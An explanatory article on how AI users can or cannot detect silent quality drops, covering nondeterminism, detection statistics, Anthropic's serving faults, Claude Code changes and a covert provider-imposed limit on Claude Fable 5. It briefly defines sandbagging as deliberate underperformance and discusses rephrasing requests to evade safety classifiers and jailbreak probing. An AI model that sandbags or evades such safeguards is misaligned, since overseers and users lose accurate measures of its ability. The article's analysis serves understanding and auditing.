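# Can users detect degraded AI answers? Silent quality drops in code review and client work

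## What a silent quality drop is and why one answer does not reveal it

A silent quality drop happens when an AI system's answers get worse with no error, notice or explanation. Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs that write text or code in reply to a request. People reach them through a chat window, a coding tool or an endpoint, which is the address where software sends requests to a provider's model.

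Suppose a developer asks such a model for a function that splits a restaurant bill evenly among a group. One answer converts the total to whole cents, divides it, and distributes the leftover cents one by one, so the shares always add up to the bill. Another divides the total by the number of people and rounds each share to two decimals. Both have sensible variable names, a comment on the method, and a passing test that splits $90 three ways. But when three people split $100, the second function charges them $33.33 each and loses a cent. Now suppose the model nearly always writes the first function when it runs properly, and it wrote the second on a misconfigured server. In either case, the developer sees readable code that passes its test.

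The cent-exact function reflects the model's real ability, which is its success rate on a set of tasks when the provider runs it correctly, at full settings and without limits. A model that solves 80 of 100 tasks under these conditions has a real ability of 80% on those tasks. An error signal is anything in a response or interface that shows the user the system did not produce the answer as expected, such as an error code or a banner naming a different model. The rounding function came with no such signal. A reference answer is an answer to the same task from a system the user believes is working at its real ability. The cent-exact function would serve as one if the developer had it.

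When a model refuses a task, the user knows to look elsewhere. In an outage, the user gets an error code or no answer at all. An ordinary mistake is much harder to tell from a silent drop, because a model working at its real ability will also occasionally write the faulty rounding function. The two cases differ only in how often such answers appear.

A quality drop is no longer silent once users are told about it, even if quality falls just as far. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, openly redirected some cybersecurity and biology requests to a less powerful model, while a separate restriction on AI development work was originally "not visible to the user". A late notice does little for someone who has already used the answer. More than five weeks after the earliest fault began, Anthropic said in *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report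 on its status page, that engineers had found the causes.

Five kinds of cause can produce a silent drop:

- A serving fault is an error in the software or hardware that runs the model, like the routing bug that Anthropic, in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), found to have sent about 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers at first.
- A changed setting leaves the model as it was and alters how it runs, as when Anthropic, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, lowered its coding tool's default reasoning effort, the setting that governs how much a model works on a problem before it answers.
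- Substitution means serving a different or compressed model under the advertised model's name, and fallback means handing a request to a less capable model, with or without telling the user.
- A provider-imposed limit deliberately weakens answers to certain requests, such as the Fable 5 interventions on building AI training systems that Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted from Anthropic's own documentation.
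- Sandbagging is performance below real ability because of an instruction, training or the model's own strategy, though in *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) the word has the narrower sense of deliberate underperformance on evaluations.

### The missing comparison

A reviewer who reads the rounding function closely can find the lost cent and see that the answer is not good enough. She cannot tell whether the model could have done better, because she has only this answer. The task may have been too hard for the model, or the error may be one of its ordinary mistakes.

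An acceptable answer can also hide a drop in quality. If the model had returned a correct but clumsy function, forty lines long where it would normally have written ten, the reviewer might well have approved it, because her standard is whether the code does the job. A drop that leaves answers above that standard still leaves the user worse off, but it gives her no reason to complain.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, state the problem formally for substitution. For any request, a model has a probability distribution over possible answers. An auditor wants to know whether the advertised model's distribution matches that of whatever the provider actually runs. The user sees only text and sometimes a little technical metadata, and a single answer is one draw from the distribution of whatever the provider runs. That draw is evidence of a drop only to the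 extent that a degraded system would produce it more often than a sound one. Either system could write the rounding function, and the developer seldom knows how often each would.

Test scores have the same weakness. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out that a low score alone does not prove low capability. They do not try to determine whether a model is secretly more capable than it appears, because they cannot measure that directly.

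A model's answers can stay polished while their accuracy falls, so polish is no substitute for the comparison. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that accuracy fell within the first 20 turns of a dialogue even when the tasks got no harder, while the replies stayed locally coherent and grew more alike. Monitoring coherence would have missed the failure. The fall also came too early for an automatic detector to have a reference period, a stretch of normal operation to compare against. The cause was the build-up of conversation history rather than a change by a provider, but a reader of the replies faces the same difficulty in both cases.

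### Why answers vary when nothing has changed

Even a developer with a reference answer from last week could not safely conclude much from one worse answer today. Language models produce text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the system draws one at random. An early draw can lead the rest of the answer to take a different approach. A function that begins by converting the bill to cents makes the remainder problem easy to see, whereas one that begins by dividing a decimal number leads naturally to rounding.

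Users who want repeatable answers can set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero. The system should then always choose the most probable token. Answers still vary, however, and Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traced most of the remaining variation to server load. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can alter the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher, and the text diverges from there. The developer can't see the other users' requests, so the variation looks random to her.

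*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors running the model can have a similar effect. Models that write out long chains of reasoning are especially vulnerable, because a rounding difference in the first few tokens can change the rest of the chain. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study as finding that the accuracy of such models differed by up to 9% after changes in hardware and batch size, which in theory should not affect the results.

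The variation is large on coding tasks. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of AI systems that build websites, includes an accidental control. Two of its set-ups used the same coding model at temperature zero and differed only in what happened after a failed first attempt. Their first attempts should have matched, but 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one set-up and failed in the other. The differences went both ways. One project's pass rate (the share of its tasks on which the answer met the test's standard) fell from 30% to zero, while another's rose from zero to 25%.

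An average score can stay stable while individual results vary. *AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, ran one configuration five times on a self-hosted model. The overall quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 test scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. A user who saw one of those 16 pass and later fail would have had a convincing example of a decline that had not occurred.

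This noise can also hide a real difference in quality. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and repeated each combination of agent and model 52 times. They compared a smaller model with a larger one from the same family, which is roughly the comparison a user would need to make to notice a substitution. The larger model was clearly better on average, but its advantage was smaller than the typical spread between identical runs. When the researchers compared one run of each, the smaller model came out ahead 28% of the time. Some of that spread may have come from unannounced changes, since the models ran on commercial endpoints and the researchers could not hold the provider's software or routing constant.

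Kübler and colleagues compare two systems on the same set of tasks and look only at the flips, the tasks that one system gets right and the other gets wrong. If accuracy has not changed, a flip is as likely to be an improvement as a deterioration. Accuracy has fallen if and only if more than half of flips, in the long run, are deteriorations. A single task that used to work and now fails is only one flip, which is not enough to show that accuracy has fallen.

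### Three separate questions

Complaints about AI quality often mix three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether a particular answer is bad, which a competent reader can often settle by checking it against the task, as the reviewer did with the lost cent. The second is whether quality has fallen, which requires many answers and something to compare them with, either earlier results on the same tasks or reference answers from another system. The third is why quality has fallen, and somebody usually has to know how the provider ran the model to answer it.

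Answering one of these questions does not answer the next. A bad answer may be an ordinary mistake, and quality may drop while every answer remains good enough to use. Proving a drop reveals little about its cause. A provider may run a smaller model under the advertised name to save money or, as Cai and colleagues note, to move requests off an overloaded system. The developer would receive the same text either way. Even Anthropic, with access to its own servers, found the first reports of its 2025 faults hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

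### Hit rate and false-alarm rate

Two numbers describe how well a reviewer or a test detects degraded answers. The hit rate is the share of degraded answers flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal answers flagged. A high hit rate means little without a low false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who flags every answer has a hit rate of 100%.

Take 10,000 answers, of which 1% are degraded, and a reviewer who flags 30% of the degraded answers and 10% of the normal ones. These figures are invented for illustration, although 1% is close to the share of requests that Anthropic's routing bug affected at first. The reviewer flags 30 of the 100 degraded answers. She also flags 990 of the 9,900 normal ones. As shares of all answers:

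(0.01 × 0.30) / (0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.003 / 0.102 ≈ 0.03

Only about 3% of the answers she flags are therefore degraded, even though she flags degraded answers at three times the rate of normal ones. Her approval is equally weak evidence. Of the 8,980 answers she passes, 70 are degraded, or about 0.8%, compared with 1% of all answers.

More careful reading would not necessarily help. A model at its normal ability also makes mistakes, and a reviewer who correctly flags every faulty answer will flag those too, so her false alarms need not be errors of judgement. If she caught all 100 degraded answers but still flagged 10% of normal ones, only about 9% of the answers she flagged would be degraded. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would help more, raising that share to about 23% even at the original hit rate of 30%. But to do that, she would need some way to tell a degraded answer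 from an ordinary mistake.

A drop is also harder to notice when it affects fewer answers. If it affected every answer, the share she flags would rise from 10% to 30%, and a reviewer who kept count would probably notice within a few dozen answers. If it affected 1% of answers, the share would rise to only 10.2%.

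## How an answer loses quality without an error message

When the developer asks for her bill-splitting function, her request passes through several layers of software. One layer adds instructions to the prompt. Others pick a model and a server, set the reasoning effort, and decide how much of the earlier conversation to include. The server then produces the answer token by token, and a sampling program selects each token by a random draw. A fault in any layer can produce a worse function. Software usually raises an error when a step fails to finish, but in most of these faults every step finishes, so the developer usually sees no error message.

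### From prompt to answer

Chat and coding products usually put a system prompt before the user's message. This is a block of standing instructions about tone, length and tools that the user normally never sees. One badly chosen line in it can make many answers worse, and the user might notice only that replies have become shorter. Other edits are harmless. In October 2025, after complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, engineers found two extra line breaks around the tool descriptions in the model's requests. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the team's account of its investigation, concluded that the line breaks did not affect performance.

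Some products also choose the model. GPT-5 reached ChatGPT in August 2025 with an automatic switch that picked a model for each question. The switch soon broke for part of a day, but ChatGPT kept answering. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. Altman also promised to make it clearer which model was answering, according to the fuller text of his post reproduced by Willison (2025).

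The servers that run a model can differ too. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs), and each needs its own optimizations. Tibo reported that OpenAI's engineers tested Codex on every type of hardware in use, found slightly worse performance on some older machines, and removed those machines. A user whose requests went to them would have seen somewhat weaker answers, with nothing in her own work to explain the change.

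Most people leave reasoning effort at the default. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* lists seven levels, from "none" to "max". When OpenAI let ChatGPT subscribers choose how long GPT-5 should think, it also introduced a new default called "Standard". According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just got a new 'thinking' control*, the old default for Plus subscribers remained available as a separate option, "Extended". OpenAI announced the change, but a Plus user who missed the announcement would have seen only quicker replies.

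A language model keeps no memory between requests, so software has to resend the conversation each time. The model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, a limit called its context window. When a Codex session nearly fills the window, Codex has the model summarize the conversation, then replaces it with the summary and continues. OpenAI's tests confirmed that performance fell as the number of these compactions in a session grew.

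OpenAI's *Create a model response* describes a cruder way to handle a conversation that is too long. If a developer sets "truncation" to "auto", the oldest items drop out and the model answers from what is left. If she leaves it at "disabled", she gets an error. OpenAI now marks the option as deprecated, but the two settings show how a design choice can turn a visible error into a silent quality drop. If the developer's first message said that the shares must always add up to the bill, "auto" could drop that requirement and the model could write its function without it, with no warning to her.

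The last two steps take place on the server. Chips can do arithmetic faster with fewer digits, but the lower precision makes ties between tokens more common, so the user is more likely to get a different answer than she would have otherwise. The sampling program then picks the tokens, and faults there can be obvious. A bug in the part of Codex that forces output to follow a set format made some answers change language in mid-sentence, including an English explanation of some code that ended in Korean. OpenAI said the bug affected under 0.25% of sessions. A sampling fault that picks plausible tokens in the right language is much harder to notice.

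### What a response reports about itself

When software calls an endpoint, it receives a status code and a few labeled fields along with the text. A developer might expect a fault to show up in the status code or one of those fields.

A web server uses a status code to mark a request as successful (200) or failed (400s and 500s). A 200 means that the server processed the request, but the response may still be a refusal. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that the safety classifiers that screen requests to Claude return refusals as ordinary successful responses.

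A refusal does show up in another field, the stop reason, which records why the model stopped writing. Anthropic's most common value is "end_turn", which means the answer came to a natural end, and the company advises simply using the response in that case. Other values mark a refusal, a call to an outside tool, or an answer that reached a length limit. OpenAI's newer endpoint labels a response "completed", "failed" or "incomplete", among other values. OpenAI lists four possible reasons for an incomplete response: a token limit, a message limit, a content filter, and an interruption by new input. None of these values describes the quality of a finished answer.

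OpenAI and Anthropic also return the model's name, and Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* lists a "modelVersion" field for the same purpose. The name can show that a fallback model answered. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a developer can ask the system to retry refused requests on another model, and the response includes the name of the model that answered.

When a response is streamed, the opening message names the requested model. If a classifier stops that model partway through, another model finishes the answer, and its name appears only further down the response. After one fallback, later turns of the conversation may also go straight to the substitute for about an hour. The model field still names the substitute in those turns, but they lack the marker that flagged the original handover, so a program that checks only for the marker will miss them.

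Users can't tell how a model ran from the model name in a response, even when the name is correct. For example, a misconfigured server running Claude Sonnet 4 can still return the correct name. The provider also fills in the name itself, so a provider that secretly substituted a cheaper model could return the advertised name, and only outside tests could catch the substitution.

OpenAI once offered something closer to a version number for the whole system. In a November guide, OpenAI (2023) described the "system fingerprint" as an identifier for the current combination of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), infrastructure and configuration. If the fingerprint changed between two requests with the same settings, something had changed on OpenAI's side. Microsoft's *reproducible output* recommends using the fingerprint to monitor such changes. But the signal was noisy. In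 *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer who sent four requests to one model got the same fingerprint three times and a different one the fourth time.

OpenAI now marks the fingerprint field as deprecated. The endpoint it recommends for new projects does not list the field, and Anthropic's sample responses show no equivalent. Even a reliable fingerprint would have shown only that something had changed, not whether the change made answers better or worse.

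A few fields offer indirect clues to a drop in quality. OpenAI reports how many tokens a model used for reasoning, and a steady fall in that number over many similar requests would suggest lower effort. It also reports the service tier that handled the request, which may differ from the tier the developer asked for.

Users may not see real errors either. According to Anthropic, its coding tool Claude Code retries temporary failures up to ten times before it shows a message, so an overloaded server can look like a slow reply. If a faulty server had completed the developer's request, her rounding function could have arrived with status 200, the right model name and "end_turn".

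### Anthropic's three faults of August and September 2025

On August 5, 2025, Anthropic's system began sending some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming version with a context window of one million tokens. Short requests got worse answers on those servers, and Anthropic did not explain why. At first, about 0.8% of requests were misrouted. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, unintentionally sent more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

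About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting a small share of requests can affect that many people because each person sends so many. If 100 people send 50 requests each and 40 of the 5,000 (0.8%) are misrouted at random, about 33 people will have at least one request misrouted, and most of them will have exactly one.

Anthropic's routing was "sticky", though, so once a wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too. If each affected person gets ten misrouted requests in a row, the 40 misrouted requests reach only about four people. The other 96 see nothing unusual and may well doubt the complaints. Anthropic described the real reports as confusing and contradictory. Misrouting also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's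 Vertex AI.

A second fault was much easier to see. On August 25, Anthropic put a faulty configuration on its TPU servers, and a speed optimization there occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. An English answer might contain a Thai greeting, which a reader could spot without a reference answer, or a piece of code might contain an obvious syntax error. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 produced such output until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when engineers undid the change.

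At almost the same time, a bug in token selection began excluding the most probable token. To avoid nonsense, Anthropic's sampling program draws only from the most probable tokens, taking just enough for their probabilities to add up to a threshold such as 99%. Anthropic's models are too large for a single chip, so dozens of chips may have to share their results before the program can rank the tokens.

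Engineers had seen a related problem in December 2024, when the most probable token was sometimes dropped at temperature zero. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, had moved some operations to a more precise 32-bit format for speed. The 16-bit format rounds both 0.4012 and 0.4009 to about 0.4004, so two tokens with those probabilities tie in 16-bit but not in 32-bit. When two operations ranked different tokens highest, the most probable token could be dropped. The engineers added a workaround.

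In late August 2025, Anthropic released new sampling code meant to fix the precision problem (it gives both August 25 and August 26 as the date) and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper bug. To save time, the system found the most probable tokens by an approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely ones. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it sometimes returned completely wrong results, and the top token could disappear again.

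The bill-splitting function shows why this kind of fault can produce clean text. Suppose that, at the decisive point, the model gives a 90% probability to a token that begins the conversion to cents, 6% to one that begins a plain division, and 4% to all others. With the top token gone, the program draws from the remaining 10%, and the chance of plain division rises from 6% to 60%. When plain division is drawn, the model continues sensibly, and the developer gets a readable function that loses a cent.

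The bug also came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug only for Claude Haiku 3.5. User reports about Opus 3 were consistent with it, and the company thought it might have affected Sonnet 4 but never reproduced it there. Engineers undid the change on all three models. They also switched to an exact ranking method after finding that it no longer slowed the system as much as it once had.

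### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed the drop

Anthropic normally checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics. Engineers also made spot checks and released changes to a small group first. The evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, which Anthropic attributed partly to Claude often recovering well from isolated mistakes. A model that makes a mistake in a coding task may correct it and pass the test, even though a user would have had to wait for the correction.

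Anthropic also blamed noisy evaluations, and a rough calculation shows how much noise can hide. Take a benchmark of 500 tasks, each of which a model passes 80% of the time. The standard error of the score, a measure of how far chance alone typically moves it, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and every one of them fails, the expected score drops from 80% to 79.4%, which nobody would notice. Now take the 16% of the worst hour, and suppose that misrouting lowers the chance of passing a task from 80% to 70%. The expected score falls by 1.6 points, still less than one standard error.

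More tasks would reduce this noise, but an evaluation can detect a routing error only if its requests travel the same route as users' requests. Anthropic later said that it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch such errors, and that it had developed tests that better distinguish working set-ups from broken ones.

Engineers also had trouble tracing complaints to their causes. Anthropic's privacy rules limit their access to conversations, especially ones users have not submitted as feedback, so they often could not examine the failures they needed to reproduce. Symptoms differed across platforms and pointed to no single cause. When complaints jumped on August 29, the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change because it looked ordinary.

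### The Claude Code decline of March and April 2026

The faults of 2025 were in the systems that run and route Anthropic's models. In the spring of 2026, the problem was in Claude Code, the software around the models. Three changes to the system prompt, effort setting and conversation history it supplies made its answers worse. Anthropic said that its API, the direct connection for developers, was unaffected, so a developer who tested the same models through it would have found nothing wrong.

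On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, its Opus 4.6 model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent answers and much shorter waits on most tasks, and it also made usage allowances last longer. Anthropic explained the new default in a message inside the product, so users could have known about it.

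Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added start-up notices and made the effort selector more prominent, but most people stayed on medium effort. On April 7, Anthropic reversed the decision and called it the wrong trade-off.

A second change, on March 26, was supposed to save money for people who returned to an old session. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the reasons for each edit stay available to the model. Anthropic also keeps recently processed text in a temporary cache, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. After an hour without activity, the cache no longer holds the conversation, so the system has to process all of it again. Engineers decided to delete the older reasoning once, at that point, to shorten the text it had to process.

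A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn of the session. If a user sent a message while the model was in the middle of a task, even the reasoning behind the current step could be deleted. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The repeated deletions also caused cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits faster than expected.

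The faulty code had passed several human and automated reviews as well as automated tests. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on April 10. Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the original changes. With access to all the relevant code, the newer Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

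On April 16, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, a wordier model than its predecessor, and added length limits to Claude Code's system prompt. The limits were 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the later investigation, engineers removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

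Anthropic lowered the effort setting as a deliberate trade-off and knew the direction of the effect in advance. The repeated deletion of reasoning was a bug. Anthropic intended the length limits to shorten text but did not expect them to reduce coding quality. The three changes were hard for users to tell apart because each affected a different share of traffic on its own schedule. For part of March and April, some users had both lower effort and deleted reasoning, and between April 10 and April 16 none of the three changes was in force.

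### Anthropic's statement about demand

In its 2025 postmortem, Anthropic wrote that it never reduces model quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". On its status page, it said that it never *intentionally* degrades quality because of demand or other factors. It repeated in April 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models.

The causes Anthropic gave for the 2025 incident are consistent with these statements. Two of the faults came from routine efforts to use machines efficiently. A load-balancing change multiplied the misrouting, and the approximate ranking method was used to save time, but neither measure was meant to lower quality.

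The lower effort default is harder to reconcile with a broad reading of the promise. Users who kept the default got somewhat weaker answers because Anthropic knowingly chose that setting. Anthropic can fairly reply that the model itself had not changed and that anyone could switch back to high effort.

Anthropic said it made that choice because of long waits, which it attributed to how long the model thought, so demand may not have been the cause. Many users suspected that the company was rationing scarce computing power. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, quoted Anthropic's admission that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* went further, linking changes of this kind to an industry-wide shortage of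 computing power and citing a 48% rise in the spot price of renting graphics processors.

The suspicion is reasonable because lower effort uses fewer tokens and so frees computing power. Neither article has direct evidence that the shortage led Anthropic to change the default, and outsiders cannot check the company's account of its motives.

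## Deliberate limits that users were not told about

Anthropic's 2025 faults and 2026 Claude Code changes made answers worse as a side effect of other aims. In June 2026, the company released a model set up to give weaker answers to certain requests, and it wrote in the model's documentation that users would see no sign of this.

### The Claude Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, went only to vetted partners. In its launch post, Anthropic described restrictions on Fable 5 in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). When a safety classifier flagged a request in one of these areas, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user received a notice. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer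 than 5% of sessions.

Anthropic did not mention a fourth restriction in the launch post but described it in the system card, a 319-page document on the model's abilities and safety. The restriction applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples were software for the main stage of training, systems that spread training over many machines, and the design of chips for machine learning.

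Willison quoted the original wording on June 10. Unlike the other three safeguards, this one would "not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would not hand the request to another model. It would answer the request itself, but less effectively. Anthropic gave three examples of how it might do this:

- Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model, for instance by adding an instruction that the user never sees.
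- Steering vectors are lists of numbers that software adds to the model's internal calculations while it writes, to push its answers toward or away from some behavior.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights and leaves the rest of the model alone, so a provider can switch the altered behavior on for selected requests.

Since Fable 5 still wrote the answer, the model name in the response would have been correct. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a longer excerpt from the card, in which Anthropic expected "minimal behavioral impact" apart from the lost effectiveness in frontier development. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes of the limits caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model, but that the launched version did not increase the signs of distress.

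Researchers found the paragraph within hours of the release. Goldman (2026) collected their reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to losing access to a leading model "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior.

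Anthropic soon told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson said. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a fuller statement from the company's developer account, in which Anthropic promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, starting that week. The system card's changelog lists the change under June 11, two days after the launch.

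### What 0.03% of traffic means for the people affected

Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. To see what this implies, imagine that 100,000 organizations send Fable 5 a total of 100 million requests. The limit then affects 30,000 requests, and they come from fewer than 100 organizations. If those organizations send the average number of requests, 1,000 each, they send fewer than 100,000 between them. The affected share of their requests is therefore at least:

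30,000 / 100,000 = 30%

The assumption of average traffic is doubtful, because companies that build AI systems probably use Fable 5 far more than most. If they send ten times the average, the minimum falls to 3%, and at a hundred times the average it falls to 0.3%. It falls to the headline figure of 0.03% only if this 0.1% of organizations sends all of the model's traffic. "Concentrated" also allows for some affected requests from other organizations. If a fifth came from them, the 30% would become 24%. Within an affected company, the team that builds training systems would have a much higher share of its requests affected than the sales team.

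An accidental fault such as Anthropic's misrouting affects requests regardless of topic, whereas a classifier that looks for a topic affects the same people each time they ask about it. An engineer who works on training infrastructure every day might rarely get an undegraded answer on that subject, so she would have few normal answers from Fable 5 to compare against.

### The case for hiding the limit

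In its June 11 statement, Anthropic withdrew its original choice but still defended it. The company argued that visible safeguards take time to build because people can probe them, so they have to be robust. It said it could aim invisible safeguards more narrowly and release the model quickly "with very few false positives" (harmless requests that a classifier flags by mistake).

The argument is that a notice helps people evade a classifier, because they can rephrase a request until the notice stops appearing. To prevent this, the provider also has to flag likely rephrasings and neighboring topics, which catches harmless requests. If the limit gives no signal, the evader does not know which wording worked, and the provider can keep the classifier narrow.

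Anthropic has tested its cyber safeguards against this kind of probing. In one test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task, and it went back and tried again whenever the safeguards stopped it. But visible safeguards can hold up well. Participants in an outside bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests, although the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress toward one. The tradeoff was that the safeguards were broad, and Anthropic chose to send most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, to Opus 4.8. It has since relaxed at least one visible limit by letting Fable 5.1, the successor model, look for vulnerabilities in source code.

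Hiding a limit works less well against a capable opponent. A company that trains large models can run the code Fable 5 writes, measure its speed, and give the same job to a rival model. Anthropic had also published the list of restricted topics, so such a company knew which ones to test. The limit would have been much harder to confirm for a graduate student with one subscription and no spare computing power, who was hardly its main target.

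There is less evidence on false positives. Anthropic's figure of 0.03% does not separate requests that the classifier flagged correctly from those it flagged by mistake. It also cannot be compared with the figure of under 5% for the visible safeguards, which counts sessions and covers other topics. When Anthropic changed its approach, it did warn that users might see more false positives, which fits its account of the trade-off.

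A hidden limit makes false positives hard to count, because the people it wrongly affects have no reason to report them. The visible safeguards drew criticism for false positives at launch. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised Fable 5 but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

Anthropic's reason for restricting frontier development is separate from its reason for hiding the limits. In the system card, the company worries about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards, though it is uncertain how severe this risk is. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, replied that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried. His objection applies equally to a visible limit. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but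 also wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category.

### The case against hiding it

A hidden limit can spoil work that relies on the answer. Suppose a researcher has an idea for training models more cheaply and asks Fable 5 to write the code. If the limit makes that code slow, she may conclude that her idea is bad. If Fable 5 had refused, she would have lost a few minutes and could then have used another model. Someone testing Fable 5's skill at AI research would similarly mistake the weakened performance for the model's real ability.

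It is hard to say how often this would have happened. Anthropic maintained that the classifiers were narrow and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, imagined the model "becoming a bit dumb" when someone asked it about AI for Alzheimer's disease. That example may be unfair, since the listed topics concern training large models. The critics in Goldman's article attacked the policy itself and did not point to a project it had damaged, though a researcher whose project was damaged would have had little way of knowing.

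A user who does not know about a limit will also trust weakened answers too much. In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. An engineer under the hidden limit would have seen no fallback, and so could reasonably have taken this statement as a promise of full performance.

Once the policy became known, users had the opposite problem. Take a researcher who finds 10% of Fable 5's normal answers disappointing, and assume that every weakened answer disappoints her. If the limit affects 0.03% of her requests, the chance that it lies behind any one disappointing answer is:

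0.0003 / (0.0003 + 0.9997 × 0.10) ≈ 0.003

or about 0.3%. If it affects 30% of her requests, the chance is:

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10) ≈ 0.81

or about 81%. The 10% is invented, but the contrast does not depend much on it. A disappointing answer is almost certainly an ordinary one for most users and probably a weakened one for a few, and a researcher in a field near the restricted topics cannot tell which group she belongs to. Many more people may therefore distrust their answers than the limit ever touches.

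Critics can also point out that a user cannot appeal a decision she does not know about. But telling her helps only if the provider has some way to correct mistakes.

A hidden false positive can also do more harm than a visible one. A user who falls back to Opus 4.8 can look up that model's test scores and decide whether it is good enough for the job. In the original passage on the hidden limit, Anthropic estimated how often it would apply but gave no figure for how much worse the answers would be. Fewer false positives are a real advantage, but the users still wrongly caught would have received worse answers without knowing how much worse, or that the answers were worse at all. Anthropic's quick reversal also suggests that the safeguard never needed to be secret, though secrecy made an early release easier.

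### How Anthropic discloses fallbacks now

The revised system card treats frontier development like the other restricted topics. Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps automatically send a flagged request to the most recent Opus model and tell the user which model handled it.

Developers who use the API get a block, with a reason and a category for the refusal, unless they have set up a fallback. Some other Claude interfaces always fall back and log an event when they do. In each case the notice goes to the developer's software, so a person using an outside company's product built on Fable 5 learns about the fallback only if that company passes the notice on.

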